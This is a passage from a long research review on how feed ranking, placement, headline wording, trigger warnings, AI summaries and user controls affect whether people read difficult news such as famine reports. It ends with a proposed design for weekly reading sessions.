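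The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't have one. Their definition was also easy to meet, since it counted anyone who engaged with an unreliable type of post and then gave that type one coin or none. Ten coins shared equally between eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone who gave an unreliable post one coin may have wanted almost as much of it as of anything else.

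Participants then designed a feed for an imaginary person: a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a 21-year-old conservative. They explained what this person's ideal feed should offer, and they chose and ranked posts from a set of 15. Finally, they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

The feeds participants designed put more trustworthy sources at the top and resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their mix of political views was similar to the engagement feed's, so participants hadn't simply filtered out one side. Most found their own feeds more satisfying, and one described the engagement feed as a "war zone". But people tend to like things they have made, and unlike a real one, the engagement feed wasn't personalised.

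Four participants produced rankings much closer to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, playing the role of a social media company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy and educational posts but didn't know enough about American politics or the news outlets to recognise them. A platform that relied entirely on users' selections would have the same problem with anyone who couldn't tell good sources from bad ones.

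Choosing for somebody else may also have made participants more high-minded. Kim and colleagues used imaginary people partly so that participants wouldn't feel judged on their own tastes, but this also meant that participants didn't have to read the news they chose. One participant wanted the imaginary person to see opposing views so that they wouldn't assume their own side could do no wrong. This is a good reason to show someone unflattering material, but people may be less keen to see it when it is about them. When Milli and colleagues selected posts using Twitter users' stated preferences about their own feeds, the posts contained less criticism of the users' own side.

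Some participants left out distressing posts even when choosing for an imaginary stranger. One removed a post because they didn't "want to dive too much into darker topics" and thought the stranger didn't need to deal with it. Others valued accuracy, learning and a range of opinions, which would favor an article on pension reform or evidence against a rent cap. A feed based on these choices might therefore show people more material that is demanding or that they disagree with, but fewer reports on famines.

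## Do placement, simpler text, warnings and AI summaries help people take in hard material?

Most of the experiments in the last section changed which posts people saw. Editors and platforms can also change how the famine report appears. They can move it up the page, rewrite it in plainer language, blur its photograph behind a warning, say more about the relief effort, or have an AI model summarise it. Some of these changes are meant to get more people to open the report, and others to help people cope with it or remember it, so a change that doesn't increase clicks may still be worth making.

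### A better place on the page

*Nudges for news recommenders* (2025) describes a week-long experiment in the United Kingdom with a working news app that carried each day's articles from several major British outlets. The researchers tested two changes to environmental stories. One placed the stories prominently and highlighted them visually, and the other used software to rewrite them in simpler language. According to the trial's data archive (Mattis, 2024), 502 people completed the experiment in autumn 2023.

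People opened more environmental stories when the app made them prominent, spent longer reading them and remembered more of the information. The simpler text had no significant effect on any of these. Neither change made people less satisfied with the app. This is encouraging because adding news to people's social media feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge made their experience worse.

The trial gave the prominent stories both a better position and visual highlighting, so it can't show how much each contributed. An earlier experiment suggests that position accounts for most of the effect. In *Nudging News Readers*, Mattis, Groot Kormelink and colleagues (2024) gave 580 people in the Netherlands four lists of four articles and asked them to choose one article to read from each list. Every list had one article each on current affairs, sport, finance and entertainment, in random order. People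 were almost twice as likely to choose the top article as the ones below it.

In three of the four rounds, the current affairs article also carried a red ribbon. The three messages were that the article was "most read", that 85% of readers found it important to know about, and that reading it would make people better-informed citizens. None of the ribbons clearly increased the number of people who chose the article. All three estimated effects were slightly positive, so the ribbons may have helped a little, but only about half of the participants could later identify any one of them.

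The 85% ribbon did seem to work on people who remembered seeing it. Their odds of choosing the current affairs article were more than three times as high, though choosing the article also gave people more reason to remember its ribbon. Noticing a label can also put people off. In a separate set of interviews, one reader who tried the website thought such a ribbon came from "someone who is searching for clicks" or wanted a larger audience. In the YouTube experiment, the banner about the benefits of news didn't work either, so telling people they ought to read something looks like a weak method.

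Placement mainly gives more people a chance to learn. For example, a better position might raise the number of people who open a famine report from 10 in 100 to 20. If half of those who open it remember its main point, ten people remember it instead of five, even though nobody has read it more carefully. This could explain the British trial's result on recall.

The gains are also limited. Mattis's doctoral thesis, *Nudging News Engagement*, which includes both experiments, describes the effects of such changes as relatively small, giving the example of people being 1.5 times as likely to click on an article. That would, for example, raise the share of people who open a report from 2% to 3%. Mattis points out that small effects may add up over months, but a page has only one top slot, so moving one article there pushes another down.

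We should also be careful about applying the British result to social media. Everyone in the trial had agreed to use a news app, and the environmental stories competed only with other news, whereas a famine report on Instagram competes with friends' holiday photographs. Not all environmental news is difficult, either. It includes cheerful stories about the return of the beaver as well as reports on flood deaths. Prominent placement may also help less with material that people disagree with. On Seddik and colleagues' mock news site, large articles at the top attracted people more when the articles matched their political views.

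### Simpler words

Mental effort tends to feel unpleasant, and Shulman and colleagues found that readers of the *Washington Post* and Upworthy preferred simpler headlines. Common words, a less formal style, and short words and sentences all helped, but the number of characters made no difference at the *Post*, and longer headlines did slightly better on Upworthy.

The effect was tiny in both sets of experiments. Differences in simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in click differences at the *Post* and 0.05% at Upworthy. Shulman and colleagues argue that even so small an effect matters for a large newspaper. The *Post* had about 70 million visitors a month, and if each read three stories, a rise in the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring more than 200,000 extra readers to the simpler ones.

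They found a much larger effect in a survey experiment with 524 people, who saw ten headlines and picked the one they would read. Some of the headlines were ordinary ones for comparison. The rest were all simple for half of the participants and all complex for the other half. About 69% of the first group picked one of the simple headlines, while 44% of the second group picked one of the complex ones. The researchers then showed people three-word phrases and asked whether each had appeared in the headlines. People who had seen the simple headlines scored about half a standard deviation higher, which suggests that the other group had skimmed the complex ones.

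Editors can't easily tell by instinct which headline will get more clicks. Shulman and colleagues showed professional writers, many of them journalists, six pairs of headlines from the *Post* and asked which headline in each pair had won more clicks. The writers got three right on average, the same as guessing.

The most likely reason simpler text made no difference in the British app is that people see a headline before they decide whether to open a story and see the article only afterwards. If the software left the headlines alone, a simplified article looked the same as the original until someone opened it, so it was unlikely to attract more readers. It could still have kept people reading for longer or helped them remember more, but any such effect was too small for the trial to detect.

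The trial was also far too small to detect the kind of effect a newspaper might care about. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1%, researchers would have to show each version about 315,000 times. The *Post* and Upworthy could detect small effects because they ran thousands of tests on very large audiences. The British result is therefore better evidence against a large benefit from simplification than against a small one.

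### Which facts come first

Plainer sentences may also fail to help because they leave the important facts in the same place. In *The Unequal Challenge of Learning from Under-Informative News*, Trexler (2026) tested the effect of moving those facts. Trexler gave 2,233 Americans three political articles of about 310 words each, covering a Texas election law, a dispute over voting districts in New York, and a proposed code of ethics for the Supreme Court.

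Every version of an article had the same four main paragraphs. One explained what the story meant for policy and democracy, one described the fight between the parties, one used a lot of insiders' jargon, and one predicted what would happen next. The versions differed in the headline, a few phrases in the introduction and which paragraph came first. A comparison group got the paragraph on policy and democracy first. Three other groups started with one of the other paragraphs, and a fifth group got a teasing "clickbait" headline with the paragraphs in random order.

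Participants then answered four multiple-choice questions about each article. The table shows how many fewer they got right, on average, when an article didn't put policy and democracy first.

| Time allowed | Time a typical participant spent | Fewer correct answers, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 85 seconds | 0.10 |
| One minute | 60 seconds | 0.39 |
| Half a minute | 30 seconds | 0.64 |

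The difference was small and could be due to chance when participants had no time limit, but it was large with a 30-second limit. Trexler estimates that, under that limit, a typical participant gave up to a third fewer correct answers.

The 30-second time limit made part of this result inevitable. The questions were mainly about the paragraph on policy and democracy, and at a typical speed of around 240 words a minute, people could read only about 120 words, enough for the introduction and one of the four paragraphs. Many people who started with the paragraph on the party fight probably ran out of time before they reached the answers. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about writing styles themselves, but it is a fair imitation of how people read the news on a phone while waiting for a bus.

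People who followed politics least lost the most from the other versions. They are also the people most likely to come across news by accident in a feed. Yet participants didn't rate those versions as less informative, so an editor wouldn't learn of the problem from reader ratings.

For the article on pension reform, this suggests opening with what people of different ages will receive and leaving the row between the minister and the unions until later. Splitting up the long sentences in the sixth paragraph wouldn't help someone who stops reading after the second. Participants in Trexler's experiment didn't choose their articles, so it can't show which version more people would open. Opening with the row may well attract more clicks, in which case the editor would have to choose between reaching more people and informing readers better.

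### Do warnings put people off?

Warnings appear as a line of text before a post or as a blurred image with a button to uncover it. They are meant to let people avoid distressing material or prepare themselves for it. Critics worry that warnings encourage avoidance and make people more afraid of what they are about to see.

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) pooled 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* and found little support for the idea that warnings prepare people. An Association for Psychological Science article gives the number of studies behind each finding. In five studies, warnings made people more anxious before they saw the material. In nine, warnings made no difference to how distressed people were afterwards. In five, people who got a warning viewed the material about as often as people who didn't. In three, warnings had no effect on how well people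 understood a text.

The findings were least consistent on whether warnings affect viewing. Bridgland and colleagues conclude that warnings either have no effect or, in some circumstances, make people more likely to look. This should somewhat reassure a newspaper that fears losing readers by putting a warning on its famine report.

The National Elf Service, a website that reviews mental health research, points out that the evidence on warnings comes mostly from Western adults and that nearly all of it concerns their immediate reactions. Its reviewers add that young people have often told them they find warnings helpful. Most samples did include trauma survivors, the people warnings are designed for, and several consisted entirely of them.

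### Most people uncover the picture

Studies of Instagram's blurred images have found that most people uncover them. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022), between 80% and 85% of people said they would uncover a blurred image or did so when they had the chance. In *To look or not to look* (2024), Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi showed people a series of blurred images among more pleasant ones. Most people uncovered the first blurred image, and many went on to uncover more. People with symptoms such as depression were no more likely to leave the images covered.

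In the first experiment in *A nervous wait* (2023), 263 Americans clicked through an imitation Instagram feed for five minutes. They saw about 62 images on average, of which 20 were negative and blurred, and they uncovered 71% of the blurred ones. Just over half of the participants uncovered every blurred image they came to, and about 5% uncovered none.

Participants were more anxious at the end than at the beginning, but the pictures, the warnings or both could have caused this. In a follow-up, participants who saw only the blurred screens, and could not look behind them, also became more anxious. In a third experiment, seeing a warning screen before negative images brought no emotional benefit compared with seeing the images without one.

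These numbers probably overstate how often people uncover images in everyday life. The researchers told participants in the first experiment that they would answer questions about the images afterwards, which gave them a reason to look. The researchers excluded 34 people who said they had uncovered images because they thought the task required it, but others may have thought the same without saying so.

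A newer study found a similar result outside the laboratory. According to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary of the trigger warnings they saw over a week, and nearly 90% of those who saw one still chose to view the content. They said this was mostly out of curiosity. Victoria Bridgland, who led the study, thinks a vague warning makes people want to know what it leaves out.

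This seems hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people avoided learning things. People may look briefly at a blurred image even if they wouldn't choose to read about the same subject, because they don't yet know what the image shows and can find out with one tap. A famine headline already tells them the subject, and reading the report takes several minutes.

Warnings may still help some people even if 90% look anyway. If 97% would have looked without a warning, the warning allowed 7% of people to avoid something they didn't want to see. The diary study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether this happened. The experiments with comparison groups suggest that any such effect is small on average, though a few people may rely on warnings a great deal. In interviews for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, people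 said blurring let them choose whether to look, and one said they scroll past such posts to avoid setting themselves back.

Most people seem to overestimate how much warnings affect behaviour, especially other people's. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid material, and 71% thought it would lead others to avoid it. A platform that asked its users whether warnings work would therefore get a misleading answer.

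*A nervous wait* points out that looking at one distressing image on an engagement-driven feed could also lead to others. The platform might treat a tap made out of momentary curiosity as a sign of interest and show more images like it.

### Better warnings

If people look because a warning is vague, a more specific one should reduce the temptation. *Beyond the blur* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, found that people uncovered fewer images when each screen had a description of what it covered. In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), people who uncovered an image were about equally distressed whether or not they had read a description first.

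Vague warnings may do some harm. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hannah Willems and colleagues showed 143 adults a 12-minute film containing violence and a fatal car crash. One group first read a detailed warning that described the violence and the reactions people might have, another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction. For the next three days, participants recorded any unwanted memories of the film. Those given the vague warning had more of these memories than those given the detailed one. The group that saw only the age restriction had no such increase.

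The study had fewer than 50 people in each group, so someone should repeat it before platforms rely on it. The groups also didn't differ in overall distress, and the detailed warning didn't make people less anxious. But a specific warning takes a newspaper almost no effort to write. "Photographs of severely malnourished children" gives readers of the famine report much more information than "sensitive content", and those who continue at least know what they are agreeing to see.

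Telling people how to cope may help more than telling them what to expect. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), people who were told to distract themselves reported less distress at the images than people who got no instruction. Few other changes to warnings have made people feel better. The instruction may suit images that people come across by accident, but it is a poor fit for a famine report, because a distracted reader may learn less. A test of such instructions on news would need to measure what people remember as well as how they feel.

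Another idea is to blur the picture permanently or remove its colour. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested this with people doing a task like that of content moderators, who check whether posts break a platform's rules. Neither change reduced the negative effects of viewing disturbing images. When people could choose, they picked the blurred version only 14% of the time and the grey one 16%. Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people may fill in the missing details in their minds. But a reader who only needs to know that there is a famine doesn't have to look closely, as a moderator does to make a decision, so leaving the photograph out might work better than blurring it.

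### Stories about what people are doing

Solutions-focused reporting, also called constructive journalism, covers a problem, what people are doing about it and how well that is working. A famine report of this kind might explain which aid convoys are getting through, what is stopping the others and what a donation pays for. Many people avoid the news because it depresses them or makes them feel powerless, so this approach ought to help.

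Stressing opportunity and progress in a story changes what reporters have to find out as well as how they present it. Researchers can test a simpler version by changing a headline's emphasis. *Affective Framing of Environmental News Headlines Influences Engagement, Donations, and Memory* studies headlines that stress opportunity and progress. The argument for such headlines is that negative news gets people to read and share but can harm their mental health and discourage them from acting on slow problems such as climate change. Negative news can also make people remember a story's central details but forget or distort the rest.

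Good news doesn't reliably attract readers, though, since the experiments with Upworthy's headlines and with stories about Swedish schools pointed in opposite directions.

Some of the best evidence on willingness to act comes from a test of messages rather than journalism. Sinclair and colleagues' *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compared 17 ways of encouraging 7,624 people to do something about climate change. Messages that made the subject socially relevant did most to get people to share news articles and petitions, while exercises in thinking about the future did most to encourage actions such as driving less, eating vegetarian meals, donating or volunteering.

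Messages about how much difference people's actions make come closest to solutions-focused reporting. They raised people's estimates of that difference but weren't the most effective way to get people to act. A reader can finish a hopeful article convinced that donations save lives and still not donate. So an editor who wants a famine report to lead to action might do better to help readers picture the next few months, with and without more aid, than to reassure them that aid works.

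### AI summaries and chatbots

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of people used AI chatbots for news every week. A chatbot answers a reader's questions, and a news site can put an AI summary of a few sentences above an article. Either could make hard material much quicker to understand, but the reader then depends on the software to pick out what matters.

Trexler's experiment suggests that someone with 30 seconds for the pension article will probably learn more from three sentences on what they will receive than from the first 120 words about the row. But a summary can be accurate and still leave that out, as in "Ministers and unions have clashed over plans to change pensions". A model that follows the original article's emphasis will tend to repeat its faults. The British trial is a further reason for caution, because its software simplified articles without helping people remember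 more of them.

A language model can also rewrite material for people who would normally skip it. In an experiment with 2,000 people on an imitation social media site, the open-source model Llama 3 reworded headlines about climate science to suit sceptical readers while keeping them accurate. The rewording led people to bookmark and upvote the articles more, especially the most sceptical readers. Those who engaged with the articles as a result had moved closer to the scientific consensus by the end, but they had chosen to engage, so they may have been more open to persuasion than the rest. Bookmarks and upvotes don't show how much anybody read. Someone could also use the same method to make a false claim more appealing.

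Chatbots let readers decide what to ask, which should suit people who find the news too hard to follow. Someone who started following Brexit late could ask what a customs union is without feeling embarrassed or reading five years of articles. Someone who can't bear to look at photographs of a famine could ask where it is, what caused it and which charities are working there, and get the answers as text.

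Whether a chatbot brings up disagreeable material depends a lot on how people phrase their questions. A campaigner who asks "Why do landlords exaggerate the harm done by rent caps?" has assumed that they do, and a chatbot that accepts the assumption will supply more reasons to believe it. Asking how the number of flats to let changed after the cap came in would be more likely to bring up the unwelcome evidence. A chatbot could also question the assumption, which a ranked list of posts can't do. It is uncertain whether companies will build chatbots that do this, since users who feel contradicted may go elsewhere. People who would rather not know about a subject may also never ask about it.

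## Can features for reflection and control support engagement with hard material?

A clear headline or a prominent position can get someone to open a report on a famine, but they can still easily scroll to the next post. Some features are meant to change how people use the feed around the report, by prompting them to slow down, showing them what they have been reading, or letting them adjust the ranking.

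Many of these features draw on the ideal of deliberation, or weighing reasons before settling on a view. Deliberation requires time, reasons worth weighing, some views that conflict with one's own, and a chance to respond. Most feeds provide little of this. For example, a campaigner for a rent cap who comes across evidence against it while scrolling has a few seconds, a headline, and comments from people who may not have read past the headline.

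### What is a news recommender for?

How much deliberation a recommender should support depends on what one expects of citizens. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) describes several types of recommender, each based on a different theory of democracy.

In liberal theories, citizens need to know enough to vote and may otherwise read what they like. A liberal recommender follows people's interests, lets them change its settings and protects their privacy. Helberger accepts that some people will choose cat videos. They would still need to hear about a crisis, but a news site could report it on its general pages without changing their personal recommendations.

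Participatory theories expect citizens to take an active part in politics. A participatory recommender might suggest a political story to someone who reads only about celebrities, and it could favour emotional or even activist writing if that got people involved.

A deliberative recommender selects material that would challenge a particular reader. It could use the same personal data as an engagement ranker, but would use it, for example, to recommend good evidence against rent caps to someone who supports them. It would favour calm reporting, put different perspectives side by side and explain why it leaves some views out. Helberger doubts that social media companies will build one but thinks public broadcasters might. A critical recommender, which Helberger only sketches, would give extra prominence to minorities and others whom the news tends to ignore.

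The aims of participatory and deliberative recommenders conflict. An angry report on who caused a famine might suit a participatory recommender, while a calmer report that included the accused government's explanation would better suit a deliberative one. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* adds that research on recommenders has neglected agonism. Agonists see political conflict as permanent and don't expect rational discussion to resolve it, so they might see no need to replace the angry report.

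### Turning deliberation into a number

Software can rank articles by an ideal only after someone has turned it into a number. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek and colleagues, 2020) proposed a set of measures for this. According to Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, the measures cover how closely the topics and complexity of articles match a user's preferences, how much different users' recommendations overlap, how balanced the opinions are, and how much space alternative voices get. Measuring complexity is useful, and most audits of real feeds ignored it. But a feed that matched complexity to people's habits would keep a complex article on pension reform away from anyone used to short, simple ones.

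Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations*, tested a simpler idea based on how visible each political party is. Helberger argues that deliberation calls for equality between views, not space in proportion to their popularity. Suppose two parties have 35% support each and three have 10% each. A feed of 20 political stories that followed the polls would contain seven about each large party and two about each small one, while an equal feed would contain four about each party. A simple measure of the difference is the share of stories that would have to change, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. A ranker could swap stories until that share was close to zero.

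The experiment took place in the four weeks before the October 2022 state election in Lower Saxony, Germany. Participants used an app with articles from four regional and two national newspapers, and software identified the parties in each article. Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News* describes a plan for three groups, including one that would see every party equally often. *When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023) compares results from two groups, 65 people who saw the news as published and 78 whose feed gave priority to small parties.

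The second group read more about the Greens, the Liberals and parties in the "other" category. The groups also differed in their knowledge about the Liberals and the far right, and Lischka and colleagues conclude that people know more when they see more news about small parties. But the groups differed in both reading and knowledge only for the Liberals, so extra reading doesn't fully explain the extra knowledge. The researchers also compared the groups party by party on several outcomes, so one or two differences could easily be due to chance.

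Party preferences didn't differ between the groups, which is somewhat reassuring because the researchers had warned participants that the app might change them. But the groups were small, so a difference had to be nearly half a standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Heitz and colleagues also report that reading a lot about a party can change the direction of people's attitudes towards its issues. People chose how much to read, however, so those who read a lot may have been unusually open to persuasion.

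Counting parties is a crude way to measure deliberation. A story about a small party's expenses scandal counts as much as one about its case for a rent cap, and a famine report that names no party doesn't count at all.

The earlier Swiss study, *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, measured political views instead. For five weeks, participants used an app that hid which outlet had published each story. The software gave each article a political score based on the views of the people who read it for more than ten seconds. Liking an article tripled a reader's influence on its score, saving doubled it, and disliking removed it. The diverse feed covered the whole political range, with slightly more from the middle, while the narrow feed matched each reader's position. Heitz and colleagues describe the diverse feed as participatory rather than deliberative, because it gave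 the main viewpoints roughly proportional space.

People found the diverse feed about as useful as the narrow one, and those who used it were more tolerant of opposing views, especially if they were conservative. But the final sample included only 28 people from the diverse group and 35 from the narrow group. The researchers had recruited 265 people and assigned a fifth to each of these groups, then surveyed only those who used the app heavily. If people who disliked opposing views stopped using the diverse feed, the remaining users would look more tolerant even if nobody had become more tolerant.

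The scoring method also rates an article by who reads it rather than by what it argues. If rent cap campaigners read an article with evidence against the cap to prepare for a debate, the software would start to treat it as an article for people who share their politics.

A larger experiment, described in *It Ain't Easy*, had less encouraging results. Its 715 participants saw news that varied in how much space it gave to alternative voices and how activating its language was. These differences had very small effects at best on tolerance, support for policies and political participation. The experiment lasted a single session, so it did not test the effects of seeing such news for months.

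There is better evidence that people will open varied news. Mulder, Inel and Oosterman found that more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news service, were willing to read recommendations with a range of viewpoints, and that presentation affected how much they read. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) found that greater variety raised the share of recommendations people clicked on at DPG Media, a Belgian publisher. However, a feed can become more varied without including more difficult news, for example by adding football to celebrity news.

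### Prompts and pauses

In 2020, Twitter introduced a prompt that encouraged people to read an article when they were about to share it without having opened it. According to the company's own figures, people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. It appeared as people were deciding whether to share, unlike the YouTube banner about the benefits of news, which had no clear effect on viewing.

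The prompt reaches only people who are about to share something. In the earlier example of a simple ranking formula, that was 2 of every 100 people who saw the famine report. The prompt could also make the report less visible. Each share was worth 10 points, so if one of those two people decided not to share because of the prompt, the report's score would fall from 0.38 to just under 0.3. A platform that adds the prompt should stop its ranker from counting the lost share against the report.

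A brief pause can interrupt the habit of opening an app. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before they open a social media app and then lets them change their minds. They chose not to open it about 36% of the time. This helps people who want to scroll less, but it doesn't lead them to read anything. A pause before a famine report would give reluctant readers another opportunity to leave. A pause after the report might work better, since it would give readers a few seconds to think before a comedy clip plays. Designers would also need to check the effect on total use, since the videos that reminded people to sleep kept some of them on the app for longer.

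### Showing people what they read

People don't track the political leaning of the articles they read, so a chart of it might surprise them into reading more widely. Munson, Lee and Resnick tested this in 2013 with a browser extension that showed users the political leaning of their reading. Compared with a control group, these users' reading became modestly more balanced, equivalent to one or two extra visits a week to sites with the opposing leaning.

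A later experiment suggests why a chart might help. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024), Liu, Shivaram and colleagues asked people who had just rated 30 political articles whether the articles were politically diverse. Most thought so, but agreement dropped substantially after the researchers showed them a chart of the articles' actual political positions.

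People who see an imbalance in their reading may not correct it, or may correct it in ways that avoid the difficult material. A rent cap campaigner could balance the chart by reading about a conservative politician's home life, without reading any arguments against rent caps. The chart also measures only political balance, so someone who reads equal amounts of gossip from left and right gets a perfect result. A chart of how much time readers spent on long reports, or on subjects they had said mattered to them, would be more useful for the famine report and the pension article.

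### Choosing now, reading later

Since people choose more serious films for next week than for tonight, a feed could let them choose their serious reading in advance. The simplest version is a button that saves an article for later.

People's saved lists may favour their own political side at least as much as the articles they open do. On the mock news site that Seddik and colleagues built, participants had five minutes to open articles or add them to a read-later list. When the site showed articles in random order, the odds of saving an article were about 47% higher if it was favourable to the participant's own party. The odds of opening one were only about 12% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

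The contrast between saving and opening isn't firm, though. When the researchers left non-political articles out of the analysis, participants clearly preferred agreeable articles when opening them too. The experiment also ended after five minutes, before anyone had to go back to the list, so it provides little evidence about the more obvious risk that people never will. Someone with 200 saved articles might feel guilty about them without being any better informed, so a list needs a set time for reading as well as a way to save articles.

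### Discussion beside an article

Comment sections let people respond to articles they haven't read. In 2017, NRKbeta, the technology site of Norway's public broadcaster, began asking readers of some articles to answer three questions about the text before they could comment. The quiz gave people a reason to read the article and a moment to calm down. Passing it shows that a reader found a few facts, but not that they considered the article's argument.

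A more structured discussion could ask readers to write down the best reason on each side before they see what anyone else thinks. This would suit the evidence on rent caps, where a campaigner might have to state a landlord's argument fairly. It would be wrong for a famine report, because whether people are starving is not a two-sided question. Letting readers put questions to an aid worker would fit better there.

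All of these tools depend on who takes part. People with strong views are more likely to join a discussion, and each extra step will deter some people who are only curious. If the platform counts comments as engagement, a bitter argument may also rank higher than a small, careful discussion.

### Sliders for politics and topics

User control goes further than prompts because it lets people change the ranking. In their experiment, Liu and colleagues gave half of the 102 American participants two sliders for each of 11 subjects, such as taxes, immigration and foreign policy. One slider set how far left or right the articles should be, and the other set how many articles on the subject to show. The rest could only vote articles up or down. The researchers recruited everyone in autumn 2021, and each person voted on 30 articles, which took about an hour.

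To see whether people widened or narrowed their feeds, the researchers looked at the 200 articles the system ranked highest for each person before and after the session. They used a scale from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). An article's extremeness is its distance from zero. Diversity depends on how evenly the articles are spread across the five positions:

diversity = −(sum over positions of p × log p) ÷ log 5

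Here p is the share of articles at each position. A few imaginary feeds show how the two measures differ.

| Feed | Average extremeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares at all five positions | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Half centre, half moderately left | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| All centre | 0 | 0 |
| All strongly left | 2 | 0 |

The feeds became both milder and narrower. Average extremeness fell by 0.20 for people with sliders and by 0.08 for those without. Diversity fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.17 and 0.16.

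The sliders had opposite effects depending on how extreme people's feeds were at the start. People with sliders whose feeds started out moderately or very extreme made them milder by about 0.4 points, while similar people without sliders hardly changed theirs. People whose feeds started out mild made them slightly more extreme if they had sliders and slightly less extreme if they didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for a comfortable level of extremeness. The groups were small, though, and these differences between people with and without sliders don't pass the paper's stricter statistical threshold for testing several hypotheses at once, although the fall in diversity does.

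People with sliders said they learned more about how recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less. The extra controls may have tired them or led them to articles they found unpleasant.

The rent cap campaigner can at least use a political slider to ask for the other side's case, but the slider doesn't help a reader who wants demanding articles or fewer photographs of dead bodies. Participants also couldn't ask for a mixture, because the slider for each subject set a single average position. Someone who wanted both liberal and conservative articles on taxes could only move the slider to the middle.

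### Telling TikTok to stop

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok responds when people reject a subject. They built accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to several new ones. This let them compare the effects of different user behavior from the same starting point.

The feed personalised quickly. After an account watched 25 videos from a search for cooking, 89 of the next 200 videos in its feed were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything.

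In a first test of rejection on TikTok, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure wasn't significantly different from that of an account with no history, so TikTok responded strongly while the accounts kept rejecting the subject. The button also worked better than skipping in most later runs, but people may not find it because it is in the share menu or appears when they hold a finger on the video.

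The researchers then had some accounts start watching the subject again. They counted a "relapse" if one of these accounts got significantly more videos on the subject than an account that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and 5 of 15 after pressing the button.

A relapse is a serious failure for someone trying to give up sports betting, but the same response from the feed would be welcome to someone who took a break from news about a war and is now ready to follow it again. After the button was pressed, two-thirds of the runs showed no clear recovery within 200 videos, so a person who pressed it on a bad evening might find the subject slow to return. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test news, and their accounts watched or rejected every relevant video more consistently than most people could. The researchers also point out that a statistically significant drop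 may still be too small to satisfy a user.

If a button records that someone doesn't want to see a subject but not for how long, it can't serve both a person who wants to avoid the subject for one night and a person who never wants to see it again. Feeds should offer these as separate choices.

### Ranking by chosen values

People could also tell a feed what they care about in general. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, including caring, achievement, pleasure and independent thought. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each value. The user chooses how much weight each value gets, and the system combines the ratings and weights into a score for the post.

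Suppose a famine report scores 0.9 for caring and 0 for pleasure, while a video of a rescued puppy scores 0.4 and 0.9. A user who gives caring a weight of 1 and pleasure a weight of 0.5 sees the famine report first, by 0.90 to 0.85. If the user raises the weight on pleasure to 1, the puppy video comes first, by 1.30 to 0.90.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feeds in two unlabeled orders, one based on their values and one on engagement. They could tell which was which, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. The average correlation between the two orders was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts appeared in the same order in both, compared with 50% by chance.

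Just because people can recognise a feed doesn't mean they will read it, or that it contains more difficult material. Nothing in the list of values corresponds to importance or accuracy, so a false story about starving children can express as much care as a true one. The user also has to want the values that lead to hard material. Someone who would rather not learn about the factory that made their shirt can turn up pleasure instead.

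### Ten minutes a week

Suppose a user sets aside ten minutes each Sunday morning for hard stories. At about 240 words a minute, they could read about 2,400 words, or roughly one famine report and one article on pension reform.

The user picks some subjects in advance and asks for no photographs. If users picked every story, they might choose mostly agreeable ones, so one of the two stories comes from an editor's list, and the app shows which one. The app could include research on second-hand smoke for smokers, but it should ask people whether they smoke, and let them decline to answer, rather than infer it from their behaviour.

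The system needs to store only a few things:

- the time and length of the session, and the subjects the user chose
- how the user wants to see the stories, such as without photographs
- which stories are waiting and how far the user got with each
- any reason the user gives for leaving a story, from "not now", "too upsetting", "I know this already" and "not interested"

Only "not interested" should count as dislike, and only for that subject. The system must not infer dislike when someone misses a Sunday, postpones a story, hides a picture, stops halfway or doesn't press "like". "Too upsetting" should pause a subject for a few weeks, after which the app asks whether to bring it back.

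What the user does during the rest of the week matters even more. Suppose someone saves hard stories for Sunday, reads two that day, and scrolls past 20 on other days. An ordinary ranker would treat them as a person who ignores 91% of hard stories. The ranker should leave those 20 out of its calculations. It also shouldn't recommend famine videos at midnight because the user read carefully on Sunday.

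To test the feature, the platform should randomly choose which users to offer it to, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Comparing those who accepted with everyone else would mostly show how people who choose to read about famines already differ from other users. A third group could get a weekly session of ordinary recommendations, to separate the effect of setting aside time from the effect of the stories.

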